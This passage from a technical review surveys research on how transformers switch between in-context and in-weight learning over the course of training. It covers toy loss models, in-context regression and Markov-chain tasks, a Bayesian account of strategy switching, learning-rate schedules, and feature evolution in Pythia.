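Singh and colleagues found that ICL forms less easily when CIWL is impossible, even though CIWL eventually replaces ICL in ordinary training. When they reshuffled the labels for every input, so that only ICL could work, the network got stuck on a plateau and learned much more slowly than with fixed labels. When they gave it the second-layer weights from the end of an ordinary run and held them fixed, it learned ICL quickly.

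However, that second layer had been through an ICL phase and might have kept something from it. The researchers therefore trained another network on inputs that CIWL could solve but ICL could not. Second layers taken from this run between about 10 million and 32 million inputs also enabled a new network to learn ICL, but earlier and later ones did not. While learning CIWL, a network apparently builds a second layer that ICL can use until the layer becomes too specialised. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

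Whether ICL appears also depends on timing. When Singh and colleagues switched the CIWL-only network to ordinary inputs early in its training, ICL appeared briefly and then faded. When they switched it late, ICL never appeared. Both kinds of run ended with CIWL, so the timing of the switch changed the trajectory but not the final method.

They also ruled out two simpler explanations. CIWL developed almost as usual when they prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous item, so ICL is not a necessary step towards it. They then switched off, from the beginning, the three first-layer heads that had supported ICL. It still formed, only slightly later, so it did not depend on a few heads that happened to start in a favourable state.

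### A loss whose minimum leaves out the early mechanism

Singh and colleagues summarised these interactions in a toy model that learns four vectors, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, by gradient descent on the loss

$$L = \big(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \mu\big)\,\|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2 .$$

The starred vectors are fixed targets, and $\otimes$ forms all products of the vectors' entries. The vectors $a$ and $d$ stand for the first layer in its ICL and CIWL roles respectively, while $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared second layer. Each mechanism works only if all three of its vectors match their targets. The loss multiplies the two errors, so learning either mechanism reduces it, but because of $\mu$, perfect ICL still leaves some loss. The last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ at the same time.

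When $\mu$ and $\alpha$ are positive, the first factor is at least $\mu$, so the product can be zero only if the CIWL error is zero. That requires a non-zero $d$, so the last term vanishes only if $a = 0$. All the minimisers therefore have a perfect CIWL mechanism and no ICL component, and they differ only in how they divide the overall scale among $b$, $c$ and $d$. A correct and complete analysis of the minimum would not include ICL.

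In the simulations, $a$, $b$ and $c$ had 20 entries each and $d$ had 160, which makes $d$ slower to learn. Both $\mu$ and $\alpha$ were 0.1, and all entries started as random draws from a standard normal distribution. In the main example, the ICL error dropped first, and the ICL mechanism was almost fully learned after about 5,000 iterations. Then $d$ developed and $a$ returned to zero. Most of the twelve random starts gave the same pattern, but some never left the initial plateau.

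A reduced version shows why. Suppose that $b$ and $c$ are already right, that all the targets have size 1, and that the model has learned a fraction $x$ of $a^*$ and a fraction $y$ of $d^*$. The loss is then

$$L = \big((1-x)^2 + \mu\big)(1-y)^2 + \alpha x^2y^2 .$$

It starts at 1.1 when both fractions are zero, and learning $a$ alone brings it down to 0.1. This also makes the initial pressure to learn $d$ eleven times weaker, since the slope in $y$ falls from 2.2 to 0.2. ICL therefore delays the mechanism that will replace it. But the slope is not zero, so $y$ keeps growing. For any given $y$, the loss is lowest at

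$$x = \frac{(1-y)^2}{(1-y)^2 + \alpha y^2} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, this means ICL stays almost intact for a long time and then collapses. The value of $x$ is 0.91 when CIWL is half learned, 0.53 when three-quarters learned, and 0.11 when nine-tenths learned.

If $\mu$ is zero, a network with perfect ICL and no CIWL also has zero loss, so the optimum is no longer unique and the faster mechanism prevails. In simulations with $\mu = 0$, $a$ persisted and $d$ went to zero.

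Singh and colleagues chose this loss to imitate the transformer and did not derive it from the transformer's equations. They built in CIWL's long-run advantage by hand, so the model cannot explain where that advantage comes from. The model also made a prediction they had not planned, that CIWL would get slightly worse briefly as ICL formed. When they looked again at the transformer's loss curves, they found a similar brief worsening.

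### Making the example identical to the query

The toy model suggested that ICL would last if it were no worse than CIWL in the long run. In the image task, ICL has to match two different drawings of a character, while CIWL matches a drawing to a label that never changes. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by making the matching image in the context identical to the query. Each character still had 20 drawings, so CIWL was no harder than before. ICL persisted, and accuracy on the Flip test approached 100 per cent. This supports the 2023 suggestion that ICL is at a disadvantage because its matching is imperfect.

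They repeated the intervention in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs and eight labelled images per input. ICL showed no sign of declining. But larger networks lose ICL much more slowly, and in the comparison run with ordinary images it had not fully faded when training stopped. The result is therefore encouraging, but it is only weak evidence about what would happen with much longer training.

ICL can return after it fades, as it did in a two-layer network with MLPs trained on five drawings per character. Singh and colleagues therefore limited their main analysis of long-run behaviour to networks without MLPs.

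### Separate circuits in a race

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, explain a similar rise and fall without any shared parts. They trained a single attention layer followed by an MLP. They used $K$ random vectors in place of images, each with one of two labels. Each input contained $N = 100$ labelled vectors and a query identical to one of them. The network memorised the labels and never learned in context when the training set had far fewer than 10,000 vectors, but it learned in context when the set had far more. Near 10,000, the outcome depended on the random seed.

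One might suppose that the MLP ran out of room, but separate experiments showed that it could memorise much larger sets. Nguyen and Reddy argue that speed decides the outcome. In their simplified model, the attention layer and the MLP each produce a score, and the network adds the two. The attention layer has only two parameters, $\beta$ for how sharply it picks out the matching vector and $w$ for how strongly it copies the label. At first they grow according to

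$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\big(e^\beta - c_2 w\big), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^\beta ,$$

where $c_1$ measures how much error the MLP still leaves and $c_2$ is a number between 0 and 1. As the MLP memorises, $c_1$ shrinks and attention learns more slowly. If the MLP finishes first, ICL never forms. The time that ICL needs depends exponentially on the starting value of $\beta$, which explains why seeds matter so much near the threshold. The theory also predicts that the threshold grows like $N^{1.43}$, and the measured exponent was 1.41. Few theories of this kind have passed such a precise test.

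After ICL has formed, the loss is approximately

$$c_3\,e^{-w} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2 ,$$

where $c_3$ falls as the MLP memorises and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on $w$. The best $w$ satisfies $w e^w = c_3/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it is 5.2 when $c_3$ is 1, 1.7 when $c_3$ is 0.01, and 0.09 when $c_3$ is 0.0001. At $w = 5.2$, the factor $e^{-w}$ makes memorisation about 190 times slower, but it doesn't stop it. As the MLP gradually takes over, the penalty removes the copying mechanism.

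In this account, ICL fades only because of the penalty. Without it, $w$ keeps growing and ICL remains. In the full network, too, ICL faded only when Nguyen and Reddy penalised the attention layer more heavily than the MLP. But in 2023 Singh and colleagues saw ICL fade with no penalty. The difference may arise because Nguyen and Reddy always included an exact copy of the query among the labelled examples. ICL later persisted in the image task under the same condition, so attention may have had no disadvantage in their network until they penalised it. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither set of experiments tested it directly.

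The two accounts also differ on whether the mechanisms share parts, possibly because the architectures differ. In the network with a single attention layer, the MLP can memorise without attention, so the mechanisms have little to share. The two-layer network has no MLP, so both mechanisms have to use the same attention heads.

### Other tasks, architectures and stopping times

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) also reports that ICL gradually gives way to IWL, in a task where the network classifies points in three dimensions. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) extends the race account with two thresholds. At the first, the data become diverse enough that memorisation is slower than the general method. The second depends on the network's capacity. The two thresholds could explain why some experiments seem to show a race and others a lack of capacity. In *You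 Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) dispute that competing circuits are needed to explain the fading, because models with fixed features show the same fading in a regression task.

Architecture seems to matter more than the 2023 experiments with depth suggested. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) reports that model size strongly affects the balance between ICL and IWL, and suggests that a larger image encoder leads a network to ignore the context. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the task with fixed labels. It finds more ICL in looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, and in transformers that start shallow and gain layers during training, than in an ordinary transformer of the same effective depth. The looped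 transformers sometimes had weaker IWL. Those that gained layers had both abilities, apparently inherited from the shallow stage. If that is right, the mechanism in the finished network depends on how it grew as well as on its final architecture.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats a network's method as a rational adaptation to its data. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, object that such accounts focus on which method is best in the long run and do not easily explain the changes during training. They argue that the order in which methods appear also depends on how hard each one is to learn. In their version of the image task, networks trained with permanent labels moved from ICL towards IWL. ICL came second when the task was to predict points on a sine wave that changed moderately from step to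 step.

Ku and colleagues also varied how often the labels in the context were correct. When these were always correct, the network still relied strongly on ICL at the end of training, even if each character always had the same label. They describe these networks as converged and suggest that IWL may be too hard to learn. But the runs lasted 50,000 steps with 128 inputs each, or 6.4 million in total, and after that many inputs ICL and CIWL still coexisted in the two-layer network of Singh and colleagues. The learning rate also fell along a cosine curve, which makes any run level off towards its end. ICL might have faded in these networks if training had continued at a higher learning rate.

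## Linear regression in context: predicting the course of training, not only its end

Researchers needed very long runs to find out which method would prevail in the image-labelling experiments. Linear regression is a simpler in-context task for which the best possible predictor has an exact formula, so researchers can measure how far a network is from that predictor at any checkpoint. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used this task in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* to test whether a transformer trained on a limited set of problems can solve new ones.

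### Two ideal predictors

Each regression problem, or task, is a list $w$ of eight numbers. An input contains 16 pairs $(x_k, y_k)$, where $x_k$ is a list of eight random numbers and $y_k$ is $w \cdot x_k$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The transformer has to predict each $y_k$ from $x_k$ and the earlier pairs, and its loss is the squared error.

Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew $M$ tasks from a Gaussian distribution. Every training input used one of these tasks, with new $x_k$ and new noise, so the network never saw the same input twice but could memorise the tasks.

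The best predictor on the training inputs estimates $w$ as an average of the $M$ training tasks, with more weight on those that fit the earlier pairs:

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_i p_i}, \qquad p_i = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}\big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

If every possible task could occur, the best predictor would be ridge regression, which fits the earlier pairs by least squares with a penalty on the size of $w$:

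$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the earlier $x_j$, and $y$ lists their outputs. Ridge does not use the training tasks at all.

The difference is visible in a one-dimensional case where the only training tasks are the slopes 1 and −1, and a new task has slope 0.3. After one noiseless example at $x = 1$, the memorising predictor, which averages over the training tasks, estimates a slope of 0.83, and ridge estimates 0.24. After ten such examples, the memorising predictor puts almost all its weight on slope 1, so its estimate is further from the true slope, while ridge estimates 0.29.

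For any finite $M$, the training-task average has the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution. It is the only predictor that achieves this loss, although many parameter settings might produce the same predictions. An endpoint analysis would therefore predict that a transformer trained on this task computes the average.

### Above a threshold, training leads elsewhere

This prediction held for small $M$. Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer for 500,000 steps, with 256 inputs per step. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's errors closely matched those of the training-task average. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on unseen tasks than the average would have, but its training loss was higher than the optimum.

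To test whether insufficient training was the explanation, they trained the network on two and four times as much data. Between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, this moved its predictions away from ridge, as one would expect. From 32,768 tasks upwards, it moved them closer to ridge. The two ideal predictors become more alike as $M$ grows, but at 32,768 tasks the average was still much worse than ridge on unseen tasks, so the move towards ridge was not simply a result of the two coinciding.

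A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it for 2 million steps instead of 500,000 did not change the threshold. With up to 1,024 tasks, this network came closest to ridge at a step that grew roughly like $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, and then moved away from it. At that rate, quadrupling the number of tasks would only have doubled the number of steps needed to reach the closest point, but above the threshold the distance to ridge kept falling until the end of the run. Raventós and colleagues interpret this as a change in the learning dynamics at the threshold, though they caution that the runs were finite and the learning rate declined during them.

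They also considered whether the network was storing the tasks imprecisely. They blurred each task in the average into a small cloud, choosing the width that worked best on unseen tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred average.

Another test compared the parameters of the trained networks. When two networks lie in the same valley of the loss, the loss rises little along the straight line between their parameters. Networks trained on very many tasks were in the same valley as a network trained on unlimited tasks, but those trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks were separated from it by a large rise in loss. These results suggest that, above the threshold, the second of the four steps from an optimum to a checkpoint fails, because training moves toward a solution other than the optimum.

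### A detour through ridge

Even below the threshold, a network may not approach the optimal solution directly. Madhur Panwar and others noticed that performance on unseen tasks can improve and then get worse during training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this pattern, which they call *transient ridge*, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps, without weight decay. All the networks started from the same weights, and each larger set of tasks contained all the smaller sets.

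| Training tasks | Step with the lowest loss on unseen tasks | Behaviour at step 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | training-task average |
| 32 | 3,180 | training-task average |
| 64 | 9,200 | training-task average |
| 128 | 14,700 | training-task average |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 512 | 34,400 | ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge |

With 128 tasks, the network would look like a general regression method at step 14,700 and like a memoriser at step 150,000.

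To follow the networks between these points, Carroll and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same 512 inputs, all from a task that was in every training set. Each checkpoint made 16 predictions per input, which gave a list of 8,192 numbers. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these lists varied most across all runs. The first direction mainly tracked progress on the shared task. The second tracked the difference between ridge and the training-task average, even though the analysis did not include either ideal predictor's outputs.

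In a plot of these two directions, networks trained on few tasks went straight to the average. With more tasks, the paths bent further towards ridge before turning back, and with 362 tasks or more they went to ridge and stayed there. Paths in such plots can bend even when the underlying motion is random, and the two directions accounted for only 27.5 per cent of the variation. Carroll and colleagues therefore trust the bends mainly because they coincide with the changes in loss on unseen tasks.

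The threshold was a few hundred tasks here and more than 16,000 for Raventós and colleagues, although the networks were trained on similar numbers of inputs (154 million and 128 million). The networks, noise and learning-rate schedule all differed, so the cause of the gap is unclear. But the number of tasks at which transformers switch to ridge regression evidently varies between setups.

### Loss against complexity

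Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with a result from Bayesian statistics. Imagine choosing a network's parameters at random, with a higher probability for parameters that explain the data better. The total probability of a region then depends on how low its loss is and on how many settings of the parameters achieve roughly that loss. After $n$ data points, the probability of the region around a solution is roughly proportional to

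$$e^{-n\ell}\, n^{-\lambda},$$

where $\ell$ is its loss and $\lambda$ its *local learning coefficient*. This coefficient is a kind of effective parameter count, and it is lower when more small changes to the parameters leave the loss almost unchanged. Comparing ridge with the memorising solution gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{ridge})}{P(\text{memorising})} \approx (\lambda_{\text{mem}} - \lambda_{\text{ridge}})\log n \;-\; (\ell_{\text{ridge}} - \ell_{\text{mem}})\,n .$$

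If the memorising solution is more complex but has a lower loss, the first term favours ridge and the second favours memorisation. The first term grows as $\log n$ and the second as $n$, so memorisation is eventually preferred. With a complexity gap of 20, the switch happens at about 20,000 data points if the loss gap is 0.01, and at about 250,000 if it is 0.001.

This would account for all three kinds of path. With few tasks, memorising them is simpler and more accurate than ridge, so the network does so without first approaching ridge. With more tasks, memorisation becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, so the network spends longer near ridge. With very many tasks, the network would need more training than it received to leave ridge.

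Carroll and colleagues checked this by estimating $\lambda$ for the finished networks from the average rise in loss after small random changes to the parameters. Among networks that had learned the training-task average, the estimate rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge at about the point where the detour first appeared, as the explanation requires. However, the estimate stopped rising above 32 tasks, perhaps because those networks only partly approximated the average. Estimates made during training were also mixed. In some runs, complexity jumped when the network left ridge, but runs with more tasks often showed no clear jump.

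The larger difficulty is that the formula describes random sampling of parameters, but these networks learned by gradient descent. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet derived a corresponding principle for gradient descent. Taken literally, the formula also implies that every network will eventually leave ridge, but the networks above the threshold did not. Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion about why. Those networks might have lacked the capacity to memorise so many tasks, needed more training, or lost the ability to change, since many internal weights can collapse towards zero late in training.

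The trade-off also doesn't explain grokking, since if two solutions fit the training data equally well, it should favor the simpler one from the start. Carroll and colleagues suggest that smaller terms that the formula leaves out might explain the late switch.

### Four algorithms for Markov chains

Regression has two ideal predictors, but other tasks have more. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from ten-state Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each training sequence came from one of $N$ fixed chains, with $N$ between 4 and 2,048.

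Park and colleagues describe four algorithms that a network could use. The network can retrieve, by finding which training chains resemble the sequence and averaging their predictions, or it can infer the probabilities from the sequence alone. In either case, it can use how often each state occurs or how often one state follows another.

Suppose there are only two states and the sequence so far is ABABABA. The training set contains two chains, one that switches state with probability 0.9 and one that switches with probability 0.1.

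| Algorithm | How it predicts | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | Weights the known chains by how well they match the state frequencies | 0.50 |
| Bigram retrieval | Weights the known chains by how well they match the transitions | 0.90 |
| Unigram inference | Counts the states in the sequence | 0.43 |
| Bigram inference | Counts the transitions, adding one to each count | 0.80 |

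Both chains visit A and B equally often in the long run, so unigram retrieval cannot distinguish them. Of the four methods, bigram retrieval performs best on familiar chains and bigram inference on new ones.

Park and colleagues shuffled the states in the input to find out which algorithm a network was using. Shuffling removes information about transitions but not about frequencies. They also tested whether the network's predictions for new chains were closer to the training chains than to a random set of other chains. Networks trained on few chains used retrieval, while those trained on many chains used inference after enough training. With an intermediate number of chains, networks started with retrieval, switched to inference and then slowly went back to retrieval. With 128 chains, the error on new chains dropped after about 600 steps and later rose again, even though the error on the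 training chains stayed low.

Park and colleagues also modelled each checkpoint as a weighted mixture of the four algorithms. They fitted the weights using only familiar chains, then used the same weights to predict the network's error on new chains. This reproduced the rise and fall in performance on new chains, which is good evidence that the mixture captures what the networks were doing. They also found some internal evidence, since they could reconstruct the training chains from the network's neurons during the final retrieval phase but not while it was using bigram inference.

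The winner also depended on the design of the network and the data. Quadrupling the embedding width multiplied the number of chains needed for bigram inference by 16, apparently because a wider network memorises faster. With only two states, bigram inference almost never won, even with 2,048 chains. When each token encoded the latest transition as well as the state, the unigram retrieval phase disappeared, because the network no longer had to learn to extract transitions.

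Error on familiar chains fell smoothly through several of these changes, so they were not visible in the training loss. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports clearer stages in a similar task, where the training loss plateaus near the losses of the ideal predictors. With few chains, the paper's networks moved from retrieval based on frequencies to retrieval based on transitions.

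### One formula for the whole run

Park and colleagues had to fit new weights for every checkpoint. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Daniel Wurgaft and others, derives the weights from a formula instead. It keeps the central idea of an endpoint analysis, that a network does what is optimal, but what counts as optimal depends on how much training the network has had so far and on a preference for simple solutions.

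The formula covers a memorising predictor $M$, which is optimal for the training tasks, and a generalising predictor $G$, which is optimal for the distribution they came from. In regression, these are the training-task average and ridge. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the network's prediction should be

$$h = \sigma(\eta)\,M + \big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,G, \qquad \eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \log 2\,\big(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta\big).$$

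Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. $\Delta L$ is the loss of $G$ minus the loss of $M$ on the training distribution, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the two predictors. When $\eta$ is zero, $M$ and $G$ have equal weight.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, with the training data as evidence for one predictor over the other. An ideal Bayesian learner would fully use every training sequence, so the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. The losses of real networks fall more slowly, roughly as a power of the amount of data, so the formula uses $N^{1-\alpha}$. The complexity term acts as the prior. In principle, a predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can calculate this length exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each predictor and used the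 smallest file size. The memorising predictor must store all the tasks, so its complexity grows with $D$.

Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are free parameters. They control how quickly evidence builds up, how strongly complexity counts and the overall scale of the evidence. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the time at which memorisation overtakes generalisation:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,\big(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

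If $\alpha$ were 0.5, halving the loss gap would quadruple the time to the switch, and so would doubling the complexity term. Adding tasks shrinks the gap and raises the complexity term, so the time to the switch should grow faster than the number of tasks.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, on a version of Nguyen and Reddy's classification task, and on an urn task, in which each sequence lists the colours of balls drawn from one of $D$ urns and the network predicts the next colour. They varied the network's width, the input length and the task dimension. For each combination, they fitted the three parameters to some of the checkpoints from 11 training runs and also tested the formula on conditions left out of the fit.

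| Task | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation between predicted and measured balance of strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | $R^2$ of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last column is the more persuasive evidence. The two ideal predictors often give similar answers, so even a mixture with the wrong weights could match many of the network's predictions. The measured balance compares the network's distances from $M$ and $G$, and the researchers did not use it to fit the parameters. In the urn task, the time to the switch also grew faster than the number of tasks, as predicted.

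The formula is more general than accounts based on induction heads because it does not refer to any circuit. In the urn experiments, generalisation appeared and then faded even in a one-layer transformer that never formed induction heads. The formula also partly addresses Ku and colleagues' objection about changes during training, because it gives a different balance for each amount of training.

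But the researchers supplied much of the answer in advance by choosing the two candidate predictors. The choice is well motivated, but they could make it only because they built the tasks and knew the distribution behind them. The formula also does not apply to the earliest part of training, when a network may still use a cruder method, such as always predicting the average. Extending it to all four of Park and colleagues' algorithms should be straightforward, according to the paper, but would also require modelling the choice between frequencies and transitions.

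The formula's three parameters are fitted to training runs, so it can predict behaviour in held-out conditions of a set-up it has been fitted to, but not when a new kind of network will switch. For example, the fitted $\beta$ falls steeply as the network gets wider. This matches Park and colleagues' finding that wider networks memorise more readily, but the formula does not explain the decline or predict its size.

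The derivation of $\gamma$ is also loose. The paper defines the effective amount of data by dividing by a predictor's own loss. If each predictor had its own $\gamma$, the loss would cancel and the evidence would favour neither. The formula works only if both predictors share one $\gamma$, and the main justification for sharing it is the good fit.

### Does the threshold last?

The formula implies that the threshold of Raventós and colleagues depends on how long the network is trained. As long as memorisation has a lower training loss, $\eta$ keeps rising, and the network should eventually memorise, regardless of the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues report that in the urn task, networks kept moving slowly towards the memorising predictor even with many tasks. They regard this as refuting the claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the generalising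 predictor.

The two findings may be compatible because they rest on different measurements. Raventós and colleagues measured a network's distance from ridge, while Wurgaft and colleagues measured where a network lies between the two predictors. Suppose the predictors are 1 apart. If a network's distance from ridge falls from 0.10 to 0.08 while its distance from the training-task average falls from 1.00 to 0.95, it has moved closer to ridge, but its relative position has shifted slightly towards memorisation.

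Carroll and colleagues' results are inconclusive. Their networks trained on 362 to 724 tasks did best on unseen tasks between steps 28,300 and 39,900, long before the end of training. They may have then begun to move very slowly away from ridge regression, but the lowest point of a nearly flat, noisy error curve can fall almost anywhere by chance.

If the formula is right, networks above the threshold would still converge to the training-task average with enough training, and an endpoint analysis fails there only because the runs are too short. Raventós and colleagues' account instead implies that longer training would not help. Experiments cannot easily test which is right, because the predicted wait grows without bound as the two predictors become more alike. In the urn experiments, the last two switches that Wurgaft and colleagues observed also departed from the predicted times, as the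 networks moved towards memorisation more slowly than the formula implies.

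## Language-model pre-training: runs that end by budget

Researchers could write down ideal predictors for in-context regression and Markov chains because they had designed the tasks. For ordinary text, the ideal predictor gives each next token its true probability given all the preceding text, but nobody knows those probabilities, and many different mechanisms might produce them. No proof characterises the optimum of a large language model, or the limit that gradient descent would approach with unlimited training. Results from small networks, such as the fading of in-context learning, are therefore only hypotheses about language models until someone tests them in those models.

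### The length of a run

Developers usually decide in advance how many tokens a model will be trained on. The best-known guideline, from Hoffmann and others (2022), is about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio makes the most efficient use of a fixed amount of training computation, but a model can keep improving if trained beyond it. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them for much longer than the guideline suggests.

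*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives the token counts for the Llama and OLMo models below. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints for each size. The ratios use rounded model sizes.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
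|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 300 billion | 25 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 300 billion | 107 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 trillion | 257 |
| Pythia-160M | 300 billion | 1,875 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| OLMo-1B | 3 trillion | 3,000 |

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, say that recent production systems are trained on hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter. Models can keep learning even at these ratios. Springer and colleagues found that OLMo-1B was still improving on all their benchmarks at 3 trillion tokens, 150 times the guideline.

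Pre-training is also only the first stage of training. Many developers follow it with mid-training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of texts, then supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and often reinforcement learning. The data, and sometimes the objective, change between stages, so the optimum for one stage need not be optimal for the next.

### Why the loss settles

After a short warm-up, developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds. Cosine and linear schedules lower it over the whole run. A warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps it constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a final phase, the cooldown. Yano and colleagues report that current schedules end at 0 to 10 per cent of the maximum rate.

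A model with one parameter $w$ and loss $\tfrac12 h w^2$ is enough to show how this affects the loss curve. Each step uses a small batch of data, so the measured gradient is $hw$ plus random noise with variance $s^2$. If the learning rate $\eta$ is small and constant, the parameter keeps jumping around the minimum, and the average loss levels off at about

$$\frac{\eta s^2}{4}.$$

The loss curve is then flat even though the parameter moves at every step. Reducing $\eta$ tenfold also reduces the remaining loss tenfold. If $\eta$ falls to zero, the parameter stops wherever it is.

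The learning rates in the last tenth of the steps add up to 1 per cent of the run's total on a linear schedule that ends at zero, and 0.16 per cent on a cosine schedule. With Adam, the learning rate largely sets the length of each step, so the weights can't move far at the end of such a run, whether or not they are near a minimum.

Yano and colleagues compared learning-rate schedules on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Validation loss ended higher with a constant learning rate than with the best decaying schedule, by 0.071 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.127 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Where the loss settles therefore depends on the schedule as well as on the data and the architecture.

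The learning-rate schedule also affects the sharpness of the region where the weights end up. *Sharpness* is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. In the one-parameter model without noise, each step multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$, so training becomes unstable once the curvature $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In many networks trained by plain gradient descent, sharpness rises to about this threshold and stays near it, a behavior called the edge of stability. Lowering the learning rate raises the threshold and lets training enter sharper regions.

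Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for this effect in five language models. Exact sharpness takes too much compute to calculate for large models, so they added random noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, which used warmup-stable-decay schedules, this measure stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply during the cooldown. The evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, but the timing fits the explanation well.

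None of this directly measures how far a large model's weights move once its loss is nearly flat. The best evidence that they keep moving is indirect and comes from internal changes researchers have observed late in Pythia's training.

### From word frequencies to features

To follow such changes, researchers need to recognise the same internal feature at different checkpoints. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a *crosscoder*, an extension of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, where each direction stands for a feature, such as "plural noun". A crosscoder learns one list of features for many checkpoints, but gives each feature a separate direction at each one.

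If $a^\theta(x)$ is the activity at checkpoint $\theta$ on a token $x$, the crosscoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\,a^\theta(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b^\theta_{\text{dec}} .$$

The list $f(x)$ records how strongly each feature is active, and $\hat a^\theta(x)$ is the reconstructed activity. Training reduces the reconstruction error while penalising the use of many features. The penalty also depends on the length of each feature's direction, so that length shrinks to almost zero at checkpoints that do not need the feature. Ge and colleagues can therefore use the length to tell when a feature exists, and changes in the direction between checkpoints to tell whether the network represents it differently.

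They applied this to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints. Some features, which respond to particular tokens, existed before training and gradually decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, when each model had read about 2 billion tokens.

Before that, the models mainly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow it. Their predictions quickly matched these frequencies, and the training loss fell to near the lowest value possible from them alone. Ge and colleagues call this the statistical phase and the rest of training the feature phase. More complex features tended to peak later, although the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 features that another language model rated for complexity.

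The feature phase refines what the model learned in the statistical phase, since the model still matches the frequencies of tokens and token pairs, but the internal representation changes much more. For most features, the directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles. They rotated more slowly after that, and at the end of training they were still clearly similar to what they had been just after step 1,000.

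Most features that formed during training lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints came from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that emerged around then must have lasted almost to the end to pass 60 per cent. However, the crosscoder assumes that a feature responds to the same text at every checkpoint, so if a network gradually changed what a feature responds to, it would probably show up as one feature fading and another growing.

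The features that matter most for a task can also change. In "the teachers near the desk are", for example, the verb has to agree with "teachers", not "desk". Ge and colleagues found features for plural nouns and for the phrases that come between noun and verb. Most features persisted, but three of the features for these phrases were each the largest contributor to the right verb form at different points in training.

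### Attention heads that change their role

Attention heads can also change their function. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) argued that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning generally. Other researchers later found heads that carry a summary of the task, known as a *function vector*. For example, such a head's average output on prompts that list countries with their capitals can make the model name a capital even when the examples in a new prompt have shuffled answers.

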